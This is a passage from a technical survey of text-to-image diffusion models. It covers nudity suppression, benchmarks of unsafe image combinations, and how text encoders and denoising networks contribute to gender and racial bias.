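Schramowski and colleagues also proposed a way to suppress such images, which gave the paper its name. At each step, the denoising network normally makes one prediction with the prompt $p$ and one without it. Safe Latent Diffusion adds a third, for a text $S$ that lists unwanted content such as nudity, blood and weapons, and subtracts a correction $\gamma$:

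$$\bar{\epsilon}=\epsilon(z)+s_g\big(\epsilon(z,p)-\epsilon(z)-\gamma\big),\qquad \gamma=\mu\,\big(\epsilon(z,S)-\epsilon(z)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon(z)$ is the prediction without a prompt and $s_g$ is the guidance scale. The factor $\mu$ is zero wherever the prompt isn't pushing the image toward the unwanted content, so the rest of the picture stays mostly unchanged. The full method also starts after a few steps and grows stronger over time.

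At the strongest setting, the share of flagged images on I2P fell from 39% to 9%, about the classifier's false-alarm rate. On the country prompts, a slightly weaker setting reduced nudity to 12% for Japan and 9% on average. The countries with the most nudity beforehand still tended to have the most afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

The method needs no outside classifier, so the network must have learned enough about nudity and violence for the method to steer images away from them. This is evidence that the images can be controlled, but it doesn't show whether the link between a country and nudity came from the text encoder or the denoising network.

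### Newer models on the same prompts

Recent models produce far less nudity on I2P. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) tested versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX that need only four denoising steps. *InGuard* (Alibaba AAIG, 2026) tested five other models on I2P's sexual prompts and used a vision-language model, Qwen3.7-Plus, to flag the images. Both studies also used more explicit prompts.

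| Model | Flagged by | I2P | More explicit prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | NudeNet | 4.5% | 32.3% |
| FLUX Schnell | NudeNet | 4.3% | 23.5% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3.7-Plus | 16.5% | 64.1% |
| HunyuanImage-2.1 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Qwen3.7-Plus | 4.3% | 51.7% |
| InternVL-U | Qwen3.7-Plus | 4.3% | 47.1% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base-9B | Qwen3.7-Plus | 3.2% | 30.5% |

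These figures aren't directly comparable with the 35% for Stable Diffusion 1.4, because the results depend heavily on the detector. On the same I2P images, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker flagged 13–14%, while NudeNet found nudity in only about 4%. Chance also affects the results. When Ziv and Sharif made five images per prompt, NudeNet flagged at least one image for about 11% of the prompts.

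The last column shows that all these models draw nudity readily enough when a prompt describes it, so the low rates aren't due to an inability to draw it. Cleaner training data and more detailed captions may have weakened the old associations. But some of the drop would have happened without those changes. I2P's prompts came from images that early versions of Stable Diffusion had made, so they are biased toward words that led those particular models to produce unsafe images. A newer model could have just as many bad associations with other words and still do well on I2P.

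### Two harmless things in one picture

A picture of a syringe or of white powder is harmless, but the two together suggest drug use. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) built TwoHamsters, a benchmark of such combinations. They asked a language model to suggest pairs while playing people of different ages, faiths and occupations, and experts kept 51. The pairs cover hate, violence, regulated goods, public crises, sexual content and harassment. A language model then wrote the prompts. Of the roughly 20,000 in the final set, 5,851 combine a pair in one scene, and most of the others include only one item from a pair.

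An image counts as a failure only if it contains both things and the scene looks unsafe. A classifier trained for the benchmark checks both conditions. The table shows failure rates, converted from the paper's scores, for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Both things appear | Both appear and the scene is unsafe | Unsafe share when both appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 48.6% | 41.5% | 85.3% |
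| SDXL | 76.8% | 71.6% | 93.2% |
| GPT-image-2 | 87.8% | 84.1% | 95.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93.4% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| FLUX.1 | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.1% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 looks safest mainly because it often leaves out one of the two things in the prompt. If it had drawn both as often as FLUX.1 did, and the share of those images that were unsafe had stayed the same, its failure rate would have been about 85%. Roughly three-quarters of the gap in failure rates therefore comes from FLUX.1 being better at drawing what the prompt describes.

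The figure for FLUX.1 is inflated, though, because the test kept only prompts that FLUX.1 had already drawn correctly. Zhang and colleagues used the model to screen the prompts and dropped about 60,000 for which its image didn't clearly show the intended content. Experts then checked the FLUX.1 images for the intended meaning. The results for the other models are better evidence, and they show the same trend.

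The last column is also high partly because any model that follows the prompt will fail if combining two things makes the picture unsafe. Some of the labels are debatable too. The benchmark treats a child with an arcade as underage gambling, but many viewers would see an ordinary day out.

Unsafe combinations can also come from pictures instead of a written scene. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-image-2 two harmless pictures and asked it to merge them, or gave it one and asked it to add what the other showed. Among the results that contained both things, 77% of the merged images and 73% of the edited images were unsafe.

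Friedrich and colleagues' model produced unsafe images after training on no flagged pictures, and the explanation they favor is composition, meaning that the model combined harmless parts into unsafe scenes. TwoHamsters makes that explanation more plausible but doesn't test it, because its models' training data may have included plenty of drug use, so they didn't necessarily have to assemble the scene from harmless parts.

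### Why a word list or a single direction falls short

Suppose a filter gives every word a weight $w$ and blocks a prompt if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. It can block one bad pair by giving both words a moderate weight. With several pairs, this can become impossible. In an invented example, a syringe with white powder is unsafe and so is a child at a slot machine, but a child with white powder (flour, say) is harmless, and a syringe beside a slot machine is merely odd. To block both unsafe pairs, the filter needs

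$$w_{\text{syringe}}+w_{\text{powder}}>t \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{child}}+w_{\text{slot machine}}>t$$

so the four weights must add up to more than $2t$. To allow both harmless pairs, it needs

$$w_{\text{child}}+w_{\text{powder}}\le t \quad\text{and}\quad w_{\text{syringe}}+w_{\text{slot machine}}\le t$$

so the same four weights must add up to at most $2t$. No choice of weights does both.

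A single "unsafe" direction has the same limit if the prompt's vector is the average of its words' vectors, because the prompt's score along any direction is then the average of separate word scores. Real text encoders adjust each word's vector to its neighbours, so a direction could pick up a relation between words that the encoder has already represented. But a direction averaged over many kinds of harm mainly keeps what they have in common, and combinations as different as a syringe with powder and a child at a slot machine share little.

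The experiments on TwoHamsters fit this account. Stable Diffusion's safety checker, which looks for explicit content, caught none of the unsafe combinations, and LlavaGuard caught 47%. After training on the benchmark, one detector's catch rate rose from 21% to 91% on new prompts for pairs it had seen in training, but only to 68% on unfamiliar pairs.

Zhang and colleagues tested nine methods for suppressing concepts in SDXL on ten of the pairs, and none worked well. The most effective reduced failures from 77% to 55%, largely because the model drew both parts of a pair less often. When both appeared, the scene was still unsafe 87% of the time, down from 94%. The method also made the model worse at drawing unrelated content, which appeared correctly in 71% of images, down from 89%.

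The team also looked for the harmful meaning inside the models. In FLUX.1, attention maps showed where each of the two things was drawn but nothing that stood for the harm. In CLIP's vector space, the unsafe images lay near or between images of the separate parts. This is weak evidence that the models don't represent the harm. An attention map shows which parts of the picture use which words, so it might miss a meaning that belongs to the whole scene. CLIP is also a different network from the one that made the pictures.

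### Storing the relation instead

A safety system could store the harmful relation itself. *TIDIER* (Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) does this for hateful stereotypes, which often pair a group of people with an object or action, such as a religious group with weapons. The system stores 49 concepts, mostly groups, and 31 patterns, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The team wrote seven of the patterns from research on hate speech and extracted the other 24 from collections of hateful text. When a prompt matches a pattern, the system replaces the whole phrase with a neutral scene that still includes the group.

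The team tested this on 1,000 prompts, 800 of them harmful. Matching offensive words alone detected explicit hate well, with an F1 score of 0.91, but scored only 0.41 on prompts whose harm was implicit. Adding the patterns raised the score for implicit harm to 0.79 and left the score for explicit hate unchanged. Replacing the whole phrase left 8% of the harmful relations intact, compared with 41% when the system changed only the object and 76% when it changed only the group.

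These results show what information a detector needs, but they don't show how an image generator represents a stereotype. The detector also still relies on a list of patterns. When the researchers removed half of its offensive terms and patterns, its score for detecting implicit harm fell from 0.81 to 0.58, so it would probably miss a stereotype that nobody had entered. They then added a component that proposes new entries for people to review, which raised the score to 0.67.

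### How this fits with 1% unsafe output from safe prompts

Friedrich and colleagues found that only about 1% of images from safe prompts were flagged, regardless of how many unsafe images the model had trained on. Recent models fail on more than 80% of the combined prompts in TwoHamsters, even though each half of the prompt is safe on its own. These results are compatible because "safe" describes whole prompts in the first study and only the separate halves in the second.

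Zhang and colleagues judge the two halves of a prompt separately. Friedrich and colleagues judge the prompt as a whole, so a description of drug use would count as unsafe even if it mentioned only a syringe and some powder. The language model that wrote the TwoHamsters prompts was told to convey the intended harm through how the two things interact, so the prompts request an unsafe scene in harmless words. A text filter caught 83% of them but, based on the published accuracy figures, also flagged about a third of the safe prompts.

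*InGuard* supports the low figure for prompts that are harmless as a whole. Across its five models, no group of harmless prompts had more than 3.2% of its images flagged, even though some of those prompts were written to come close to a forbidden subject.

The country prompts are harder to reconcile with the 1%. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity about a third of the time, though the prompts didn't ask for it. But Friedrich and colleagues averaged over 1,000 safe prompts, which could easily include a few like this with little effect on the result. Ten prompts with a 35% unsafe rate would add only 0.35 percentage points. The training data differed too. A nationality is less likely to appear with pornography in synthetic images, many with machine-written captions, than on the open web. Their result is good evidence that most harmless prompts are safe with their model, but it can't rule out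 a strong association between a particular word and unsafe images, especially in a model trained on web captions.

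## What the text encoder contributes

The link between some countries' names and nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 could have come from either the text encoder or the denoising network. The same is true when a model draws nearly every nurse as a woman.

### How a neutral word gets a tilt

During training, CLIP moves the vector for a caption toward the vector for its own image and away from those for other images. If most images captioned "nurse" show women, the vector for "nurse" ends up closer to images of women than to images of men, because this helps CLIP match captions with images. An image generator that uses CLIP's text encoder inherits this bias, even if its own training images are different. The CLIP models that Birhane and colleagues audited in 2023 probably learned their racial associations in a similar way.

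An encoder that learns from text alone can pick up the same bias, since "nurse" appears near "she" more often than near "he". Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, report cosine similarities between word vectors trained on news articles. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. "Nurse" was closer to "woman" (0.441) than to "man" (0.255), while "philosopher" was closer to "man" (0.290) than to "woman" (0.176). "Person" was about equally close to both.

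For a generator's text encoder, researchers usually compare the neutral prompt with versions that name a gender. The scores in this example are invented.

| Word | Similarity to the "male" version | Similarity to the "female" version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.09 toward women |
| doctor | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 toward men |
| person | 0.88 | 0.88 | none |

An average over many words should use the absolute value of each gap, or "nurse" and "doctor" will partly cancel out. The effect of a gap on the images depends on how strongly the denoising network responds to it, so a gap of 0.09 doesn't mean 9% more women. The gap can also reflect how people use a phrase. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, so "male nurse" may have a more distinctive vector than "female nurse" for reasons that have little to do with the meaning of "nurse" itself.

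### LightFair: from text vectors to images

In *LightFair*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much closer the text vector for each of 80 occupations lay to the average vector for images of one gender than to that for the other. They then generated 500 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion and found that occupations with larger gaps tended to have stronger gender skews in their images.

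For six occupations, they also compared the gap before and after the denoising network. The text gap for "nurse" is

$$D_{\text{text}}=\big|\,s(\text{nurse},\ \text{male nurse})-s(\text{nurse},\ \text{female nurse})\,\big|$$

where $s$ is the cosine distance between two text vectors. The image gap has the same form but uses the average CLIP vector of the images generated from each of the three prompts. The image gaps were larger, and Han and colleagues conclude that the encoder introduces bias and the denoising network amplifies it.

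The second part of that conclusion is weaker than the first, because the two gaps aren't on the same scale. If every "nurse" image showed a woman, the average vector of those images would almost match that of the "female nurse" images. The image gap would then mostly measure how far apart CLIP's vectors for pictures of men and women are, which need not equal the difference between the two phrases. The image gap could therefore be larger even if the denoising network added nothing.

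The team's retraining experiment is more informative. They left the denoising network unchanged and added a small set of weights to the text encoder. They trained these weights mainly to make the vector for each neutral prompt equally distant from the average image of each group. To protect image quality, they used the original encoder for the first quarter of the denoising steps. The table shows how unevenly the groups appeared in the images, and lower scores mean a more even mix.

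| Model | Gender, before → after | Race, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.73 → 0.30 | 0.54 → 0.18 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.85 → 0.33 | 0.63 → 0.40 |

Changing only the encoder removed more than half of the gender skew in both models. However, the prompts all followed one template, "Photo portrait of a nurse, a person". On 30 occupation prompts from a LAION collection, the gender score for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell only from 0.61 to 0.48. Much of the correction therefore seems to depend on the wording of the prompt.

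Han and colleagues also point out that the denoising network shows little bias when the prompt specifies a gender. They take this as a sign that the bias starts in the text vectors. But a network can follow an explicit "male" or "female" and still strongly favor one gender when the prompt doesn't specify one.

### Tilted vectors and balanced pictures

A year earlier, Kuchlous and colleagues had tried to show mathematically that a biased text vector leads to biased images. Let $d$ be the distance between the vectors for "nurse" and "woman nurse". Their theorem assumes that when the text vector changes, the denoising network's prediction changes by at most $L$ times as much. These small differences add up over a denoising process of length $T$, which gives the bound

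$$\text{TV}(\text{nurse},\ \text{woman nurse})\le\sqrt{T}\,L\,d$$

TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both prompts produce the same images equally often and 1 if they have no images in common. When $d$ is small enough, a request for a nurse must produce almost the same mix of images as a request for a woman nurse. Few of the images for "nurse" can then show men, since pictures of male and female nurses hardly overlap.

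Suppose that $\sqrt{T}L$ is 100. If the two prompts' vectors are 0.001 apart, the bound is 0.1, and the prompts give nearly the same images. If the vectors are 0.05 apart, the bound is 5, which is uninformative because TV can't exceed 1. The theorem is therefore useful only when the vectors almost coincide, a condition that Kuchlous and colleagues call extremely strong. It doesn't prove their claim that an unbiased text encoder is necessary for balanced images, because a vector could lean slightly toward women while the network still produces equal numbers of men and women.

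The team found only a mild correlation across 146 professions between the gender skew in CLIP's vectors and the gender mix of the images Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated. They note that the training images are also skewed, which could explain the correlation too.

They therefore trained a small model from scratch on gender-balanced pictures. They used Stable Diffusion to make 36,000 images of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated job, with 6,000 men and 6,000 women in each group. They paired each picture with several words, such as "woman", "nurse" and "person", and encoded the text with the news-based word vectors, in which "nurse" leans toward "woman" and "philosopher" toward "man".

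An ideal network would draw equal numbers of men and women for "nurse", "person" and "philosopher". The trained network drew women in 59.6% of its nurse images, 50.4% of its person images and 44.6% of its philosopher images. It probably drew more women for "nurse" because it learned to draw only women for "woman" and partly applied this to the nearby vector for "nurse".

This design rules out the gender mix of the pictures as the cause, so it gives the most direct evidence that a text vector's tilt can skew images, but the evidence is thin. After two reviewers discarded unclear pictures, only 109 of about 170 nurse images and 130 philosopher images were left. If the model had no gender bias, a split as uneven as the one for nurses would occur about one time in 20. A difference as large as the 15 points between nurses and philosophers would occur by chance less than 3% of the time. Discarding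 more than a third of the nurse images, some because the gender was unclear, could also have shifted the result.

The effect was also modest. The tilt moved the gender split among nurses about 10 points from even, whereas some recent generators show nurses almost only as women. The small model produced images 64 pixels wide and took a single word vector as input, so the same tilt could have a larger or smaller effect in a full-size system.

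### Reading and steering the vectors

An earlier method tried to show what a word means to an image generator. Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, introduced Conceptor, which rebuilds a concept from other words in four steps:

1. Stable Diffusion generates 100 images of the concept, such as "a nurse".
2. A small network gives each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the text encoder's vocabulary a weight of zero or more.
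3. The weighted sum of the token vectors becomes an artificial word, and training adjusts the weights until Stable Diffusion can use that word to denoise the 100 images.
4. The 50 tokens with the largest weights form the description of the concept.

The team applied Conceptor to 188 concepts, including 28 professions. Its description of "secretary" included "clerk", "wife", "womens", "girl" and "ladies", and its description of "pastor" included "Nigerian" and "gospel". When the team repeated the process with other images and starting points, 72–80% of the top ten words stayed the same.

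Conceptor fits its words to finished images, so this list doesn't necessarily show what the encoder's vector for "secretary" contains. If the images show women, words such as "girl" and "ladies" help to reproduce them, whether the encoder or the denoising network made the secretaries female. The method describes how the whole system depicts a secretary but doesn't show which part introduced the bias.

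More recent work changes the text vector while the image is forming. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) describes a method called Text Embedding Steering. It first assigns each image a target, such as "a female person", so that the whole set will be balanced. During denoising, it repeatedly estimates the finished image, uses CLIP to compare the estimate with the target, and adjusts the text vector to bring the two closer. The text encoder and the denoising network stay frozen.

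On six professions in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the gender score fell from 0.85 to 0.26 and the race score from 0.63 to 0.15. Most of the reduction came from the repeated feedback. In a separate test, a single early change to the vector lowered the gender score only from 0.82 to 0.81, while repeated changes without that early step lowered it to 0.29.

These results show that the text vector can control perceived gender and race, but not where the skew began. The same limit applies to the vectors that Li and colleagues added at the bottleneck.

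### Ordinary phrases that change the mix

Most tests use a job title in a fixed sentence, but people write longer prompts, and the other words can also skew the images. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such words. A language model writes a prompt word by word, instructed to leave out gender and race. At each step, the program runs the image generator on several possible continuations and estimates the perceived gender of the person in the image from the activity in the middle of the denoising network. It keeps the continuations that sound natural and push the images toward the chosen gender.

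In Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of images showing men from 65% to 95%. For artists, adding "focusing intently" raised that share from 58% to 79%, while with "ethereally beautiful", 84% of the images showed women. The table compares prompts that the language model wrote alone with prompts from the guided search.

| Occupation | Men, before → after search for male-leaning prompts | Women, before → after search for female-leaning prompts |
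|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 40% → 61% | 52% → 87% |
| Doctor | 67% → 82% | 33% → 78% |
| Engineer | 73% → 84% | 21% → 68% |

The team also tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose text encoder other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. With standard test prompts, 49% of the people in the images were men. With prompts from the search, the share rose to 76%. Prompts from a language model simply told to make them subtly male-leaning produced 73%, so finding the weakness didn't require a sophisticated search. Like LightFair, which did worse on natural prompts, the retrained encoder seems to have learned to balance a particular kind of sentence while keeping the gender bias in words such as "focus".

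Some of the prompts that the search found were not neutral. One published example describes a doctor devoted to "her patient's well-being", and another describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl. The team used a second check to remove prompts that revealed gender before counting, but such a filter can miss some.

Other additions to a prompt change very little. *ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) generated 66,240 images of 92 occupations with SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The prompts gave no setting, a place and activity that suited the job, or an unrelated place and activity. All four models drew nurses as women in 99% of images, and the share varied by no more than 5 percentage points between the three kinds of prompt.

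The two studies are compatible because they chose their words differently. The search selected phrases because they changed the gender mix, whereas Kolli and colleagues removed settings that might suggest a stereotype. Nurses were also among the most stable cases in their study. Together, the results suggest that changing the scene leaves a strong default in place, while words about someone's manner or appearance can shift it.

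In *ContextBias*, unrelated settings also made images of different occupations look more alike, but did not make each occupation more stereotyped. The team measured uniformity with a score that is 0 when all labels for a feature are equally common and 1 when only one label appears, averaged over features such as clothing, camera angle and perceived gender. With all occupations pooled, the score rose from 0.452 without a setting to 0.499 with an unrelated one. When the team scored each occupation separately and then averaged the results, it fell from 0.724 to 0.694.

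SDXL and Qwen-Image both draw nurses as women, although SDXL reads prompts with CLIP and Qwen-Image uses a language model that also handles images. A quirk of one encoder therefore can't be the whole explanation. The models could still share a bias that their different encoders learned from similar web data, or one that their denoising networks learned from similar pictures.

### When a language model reads the prompt

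Many newer generators use a language model that can follow instructions as their text encoder. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) compared four such generators (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with two versions each of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which use CLIP and T5, an older language model that doesn't follow instructions. They generated ten images for each of 1,024 prompts and scored, from 0 to 1, how far the gender, age, ethnicity and appearance of the people shown departed from an even mix.

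On average, the group with instruction-following encoders had higher bias scores. The ranking of individual models depended partly on which vision-language model labelled the images. With InternVL3 labelling them, SANA 1.5 scored 0.862 and the four older-style generators scored between 0.806 and 0.842. With GPT-4o, FLUX.1 Kontext, one of those four generators, scored 0.886, above SANA's 0.859. The generators also differ in their training images and denoising networks, so the comparison can't show that the encoders caused the gap.

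The more biased group also followed prompts better, and Park and colleagues see a conflict between fairness and accuracy. Part of this conflict may come from the measurement, because they scored how well images match prompts using CLIP, which can make a stereotyped generator look more accurate than it is. Kuchlous and colleagues had found that CLIP scores a model that draws only male doctors and female nurses over 5% higher than a balanced model.

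The study's main suspect is the system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before the user's text, for instance to ask the language model for more visual detail. To measure its effect, the team averaged the vectors for words such as "he" and "man" into a male vector $g_m$, and did the same with female words to get $g_f$. The tilt of an occupation with vector $o$ is then

$$B(o)=\cos(g_m,o)-\cos(g_f,o)$$

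Removing the system prompt reduced the average size of this tilt. When the language model wrote out its interpretation of neutral prompts, it also used many more gendered words with the system prompt than without it. This is good evidence that the system prompt changes how the model processes text, since nothing else differed between the two conditions.

Removing the system prompt affected the images much less. The average bias score fell from 0.902 to 0.890 for Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 for SANA 1.5. SANA's gender score rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916. The system prompt is therefore a minor cause at most, and most of the skew must come from the language model's own associations, the denoising network or both.

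Park and colleagues also found that the written-out interpretations and the images agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time, which they see as a sign that the bias passes from text to image. This is weak evidence, because texts and images can often agree by chance. If 70% of the texts described men and 70% of the images showed men, the two would agree on gender 58% of the time even if they were unrelated. Also, in most of these generators, the denoising network receives only the language model's internal vectors, not the written text.

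The team's FairPro method can reduce the skew by having the language model look for likely stereotypes in each prompt and then write a new system prompt that avoids them. It lowered the average score to 0.844 for Qwen-Image and 0.790 for SANA 1.5, both still far from an even mix. A single fixed instruction to be fair made both generators slightly more biased on plain occupation prompts.

The language model's contribution is easiest to see when it rewrites the prompt before any image is made, which is an option in FLUX.2. When Park and colleagues had a language model expand plain occupation prompts, it sometimes added "his", "woman" or "late 40s". The denoising network then only has to follow the expanded prompt, so any skew in these additions comes from the language model.

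### Telling the encoder and the image network apart

Without such visible words, a skew in the images is hard to assign. Suppose that the share of women among a model's nurses is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\,g+b)}}$$

where $g$ is the vector's lean toward women, $a$ is how strongly the denoising network responds to it, and $b$ is the network's own lean when the vector is neutral. In an invented example, $a$ is 20. If $g$ is 0.11 and $b$ is 0, the encoder supplies the whole skew, and 90% of the nurses are women. If $g$ is 0 and $b$ is 2.2, the denoising network supplies it, and the share is again 90%.

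In the second case, the encoder is neutral, but changing the vector to $g=-0.11$ would still produce an even split because the new vector would lean toward men just enough to offset the network. A method that adjusts vectors until the images are balanced, as Text Embedding Steering does, therefore can't reveal the source of the bias. A method that makes the vector itself neutral, without looking at the gender mix of the output, should help only if the encoder was part of the cause.

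LightFair comes close to such a test, because its main goal was equal distances. The large drop in skew is therefore evidence that the encoder contributes to it, and the denoising network could account for some of what remained. But CLIP distances compare one summary vector per prompt, while Stable Diffusion's denoising network uses a separate vector for each token. Those token vectors may still be gender-biased after the summary vector has become neutral, or may have changed in ways that the distances don't measure.

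A cleaner experiment would train the same generator four times, once for each combination of tilted or neutral text vectors with skewed or balanced training pictures. Kuchlous and colleagues tried tilted vectors with balanced pictures on a small scale. Hakemi and colleagues trained face models that received no text and still reproduced a gender skew from their training pictures, which shows that skewed pictures can produce skewed output without tilted text vectors. Friedrich and colleagues swapped text encoders in a larger generator, but they counted unsafe images and did not measure gender.

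An easier test would use words for which the encoder and the training pictures have opposite biases. "Psychologist" may be one, since the models that Brack and colleagues trained generated mostly male psychologists, although most of those in the training pictures were women. The encoder is a plausible source of the mismatch if CLIP places "psychologist" closer to men, while the denoising network is the more likely source if CLIP places it closer to women.

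## Where and when the denoising network settles how a person looks

Text vectors influence the picture only through the denoising network, so a skew that begins in the vector for "nurse" must become a woman's hair, face and clothes somewhere in that network. Some researchers look for the layers where this happens, and others look for the denoising step after which it is hard to reverse. Much of the work on layers starts with cross-attention, which combines information from the text vectors with the image features.

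### What a word's attention map shows

In cross-attention, each image position compares its query with the words' keys and receives a weighted mix of their values. The layer computes the key and value of word $j$ from its text vector $c_j$ with two learned matrices:

$$k_j=W_k c_j,\qquad v_j=W_v c_j,\qquad o_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that image position $i$ gives to word $j$, and $o_i$ is the resulting mix. The weights for "nurse" at all positions form a map over the image that is brightest where the word has the most influence. Researchers usually add up a word's maps over many layers and steps.

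In a portrait of a nurse, the map for "nurse" may cover the face as well as the uniform. The face also shows most of the signs of perceived gender, so the regions for "nurse" and for gender can overlap. This overlap does not by itself show a stereotype.

But an attention map shows only where a word acts, not which gender it pushes the image toward, because the map leaves out the word's value vector. Suppose a patch of the face gives "nurse" a weight of 0.6. If the word's value vector leans toward female features by 0.5, the patch receives a push of 0.3 in that direction. If the vector leans equally far toward male features, the push is just as large in the opposite direction. The map at that layer and step is identical in both cases, because the weights depend only on queries and keys.

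### Overlap and skew in BiasMap

Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025), in *BIASMAP*, measured this kind of overlap in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 100 face portraits for each of 20 occupations, from prompts that mentioned neither gender nor race. A word can have a map even if it isn't in the prompt, because researchers can compute its key separately and compare it with the image's queries. The team did this for gender and race. They kept the brightest 30% of each map and divided the area that two regions share by the area they cover together:

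$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|M_{\text{gender}}\cap M_{\text{nurse}}|}{|M_{\text{gender}}\cup M_{\text{nurse}}|}$$

The score is 1 for identical regions and 0 for separate ones. Two regions placed at random would score about 0.18. The average over all occupations was 0.363 for gender and 0.414 for race.

The team then applied several existing methods for balancing the people in the images. The table shows the resulting gap between the shares of men and women, in percentage points.

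| Method | Gap between men and women | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 0.363 |
| Fair Diffusion (steers each image toward a chosen gender) | 14 | 0.393 |
| ITI-GEN (learns from reference images) | 17 | 0.358 |
| Guidance at the bottleneck | 9 | 0.312 |
| BiasMap's own method | 48 | 0.215 |

Methods that balance the output left most of the overlap in place, and Fair Diffusion increased it. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the stereotype remains inside a model whose output looks fair. BiasMap's own method adjusts the noisy image during generation to separate the two regions. It cut the overlap by 41%, but the output stayed heavily skewed.

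Another reading is that overlap doesn't measure bias, and the results for individual occupations support it. Journalists were almost evenly split between men and women (a gap of 2 points), yet their overlap of 0.434 was among the highest. Mechanics had a gap of 88 points and the lowest overlap, 0.175. Across the 20 occupations, the correlation between gap and overlap is about −0.3, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few cases. Even a balanced model would show some overlap, because any face it generates for a journalist will resemble some people's faces.

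The results for race fit the team's view better. BiasMap's method reduced the overlap for race to 0.250 and the demographic gap from 82 to 38 points. Separating the regions may have weakened a real association, but the method also changed the images in other ways that could have changed the demographic mix.

The team also checked that overlap reflects meaning. The map for "race" overlapped more with the map for "ethnicity" (0.40) than with the map for "language" (0.25). This shows that words with similar meanings act in similar places, as we would expect if their keys are similar. It doesn't show that overlap between "nurse" and "gender" makes the network draw women.

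### Changing gender through a few coarse layers

An intervention in cross-attention gives better evidence than a map. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, developed one called Entanglement-Free Attention. They add an extra entry to the list of words that each image position can draw on. For the target "female", the layer becomes

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\left[\tfrac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d},\ A(z)\right]\right)\left[V,\ V_{\text{female}}\right]$$

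where $V_{\text{female}}$ holds the values for a phrase such as "female person". A small network $A$ looks at the image features $z$ and decides how much weight each position gives them. The team trained it on pictures of women paired with prompts for men, so that it learned to supply the missing features. A penalty discouraged it from acting outside the person's outline, or at all when the person already looked female.

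For each new image, the program picks a target gender at random with equal probability. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, across 36 occupations, the deviation from an even split fell from 0.71 to 0.06, equivalent to a shift from 86–14 to 53–47. For perceived race, it fell from 0.60 to 0.04. The background changed much less than with earlier methods. When those methods changed the race of a "successful man with his house", they sometimes also changed the house, giving some groups more run-down homes.

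The even split comes from the random draw, as it did when Li and colleagues added vectors at the bottleneck, so the result doesn't show where the male default began. But it does show that changing only the layers that work on a coarse grid of 16 by 16 positions can still change a person's gender. Including layers with finer grids left the balance at 0.06 and disturbed the background slightly more.

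BiasMap singles out finer layers than these. Its overlap scores reached 0.48 in the finest layers, which are 64 positions wide, but only 0.15 to 0.29 in the 16-by-16 layers. An intervention therefore has to target different layers from those where the two regions overlap most.

Other researchers use attention features to measure bias without a classifier. *Probing intrinsic bias* (2026) compares how similar the features inside SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5 are, across layers and steps, when the models generate images with different attributes. One reason for avoiding a classifier was that FairFace, which is commonly used to classify perceived race, failed to detect 69% of the Native American faces that SDXL generated. At certain layers and steps, the similarities correlated with the categories that external classifiers use. This agreement supports the method where classifiers work well, but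 people would have to label the images to check it for groups that classifiers miss.

### Editing the keys and values

Other methods change the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$ permanently. In Unified Concept Editing, which Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, the editor lists a set $E$ of words to change and a set $P$ to preserve. The new matrix should turn each edited word's vector $c_i$ into a chosen target $v_i^*$ and treat the preserved words as before:

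$$\min_W\ \sum_{i\in E}\lVert Wc_i-v_i^*\rVert^2+\sum_{j\in P}\lVert Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\rVert^2$$

This is a least-squares problem, so a formula gives the answer directly, without any training:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{i\in E}v_i^*c_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i\in E}c_ic_i^{\top}+\sum_{j\in P}c_jc_j^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

The vectors for "doctor" and "teacher" are partly aligned, so the formula cannot change one and leave the other exactly as it was, as it could if they were at right angles. The new matrix is therefore a compromise, and the list of preserved words limits how much those words change.

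The target depends on the purpose. To suppress nudity, the team used the output for an empty prompt. To balance the gender of doctors, they used

$$v^*=W^{\text{old}}\big(c_{\text{doctor}}+\alpha_1 c_{\text{male}}+\alpha_2 c_{\text{female}}\big)$$

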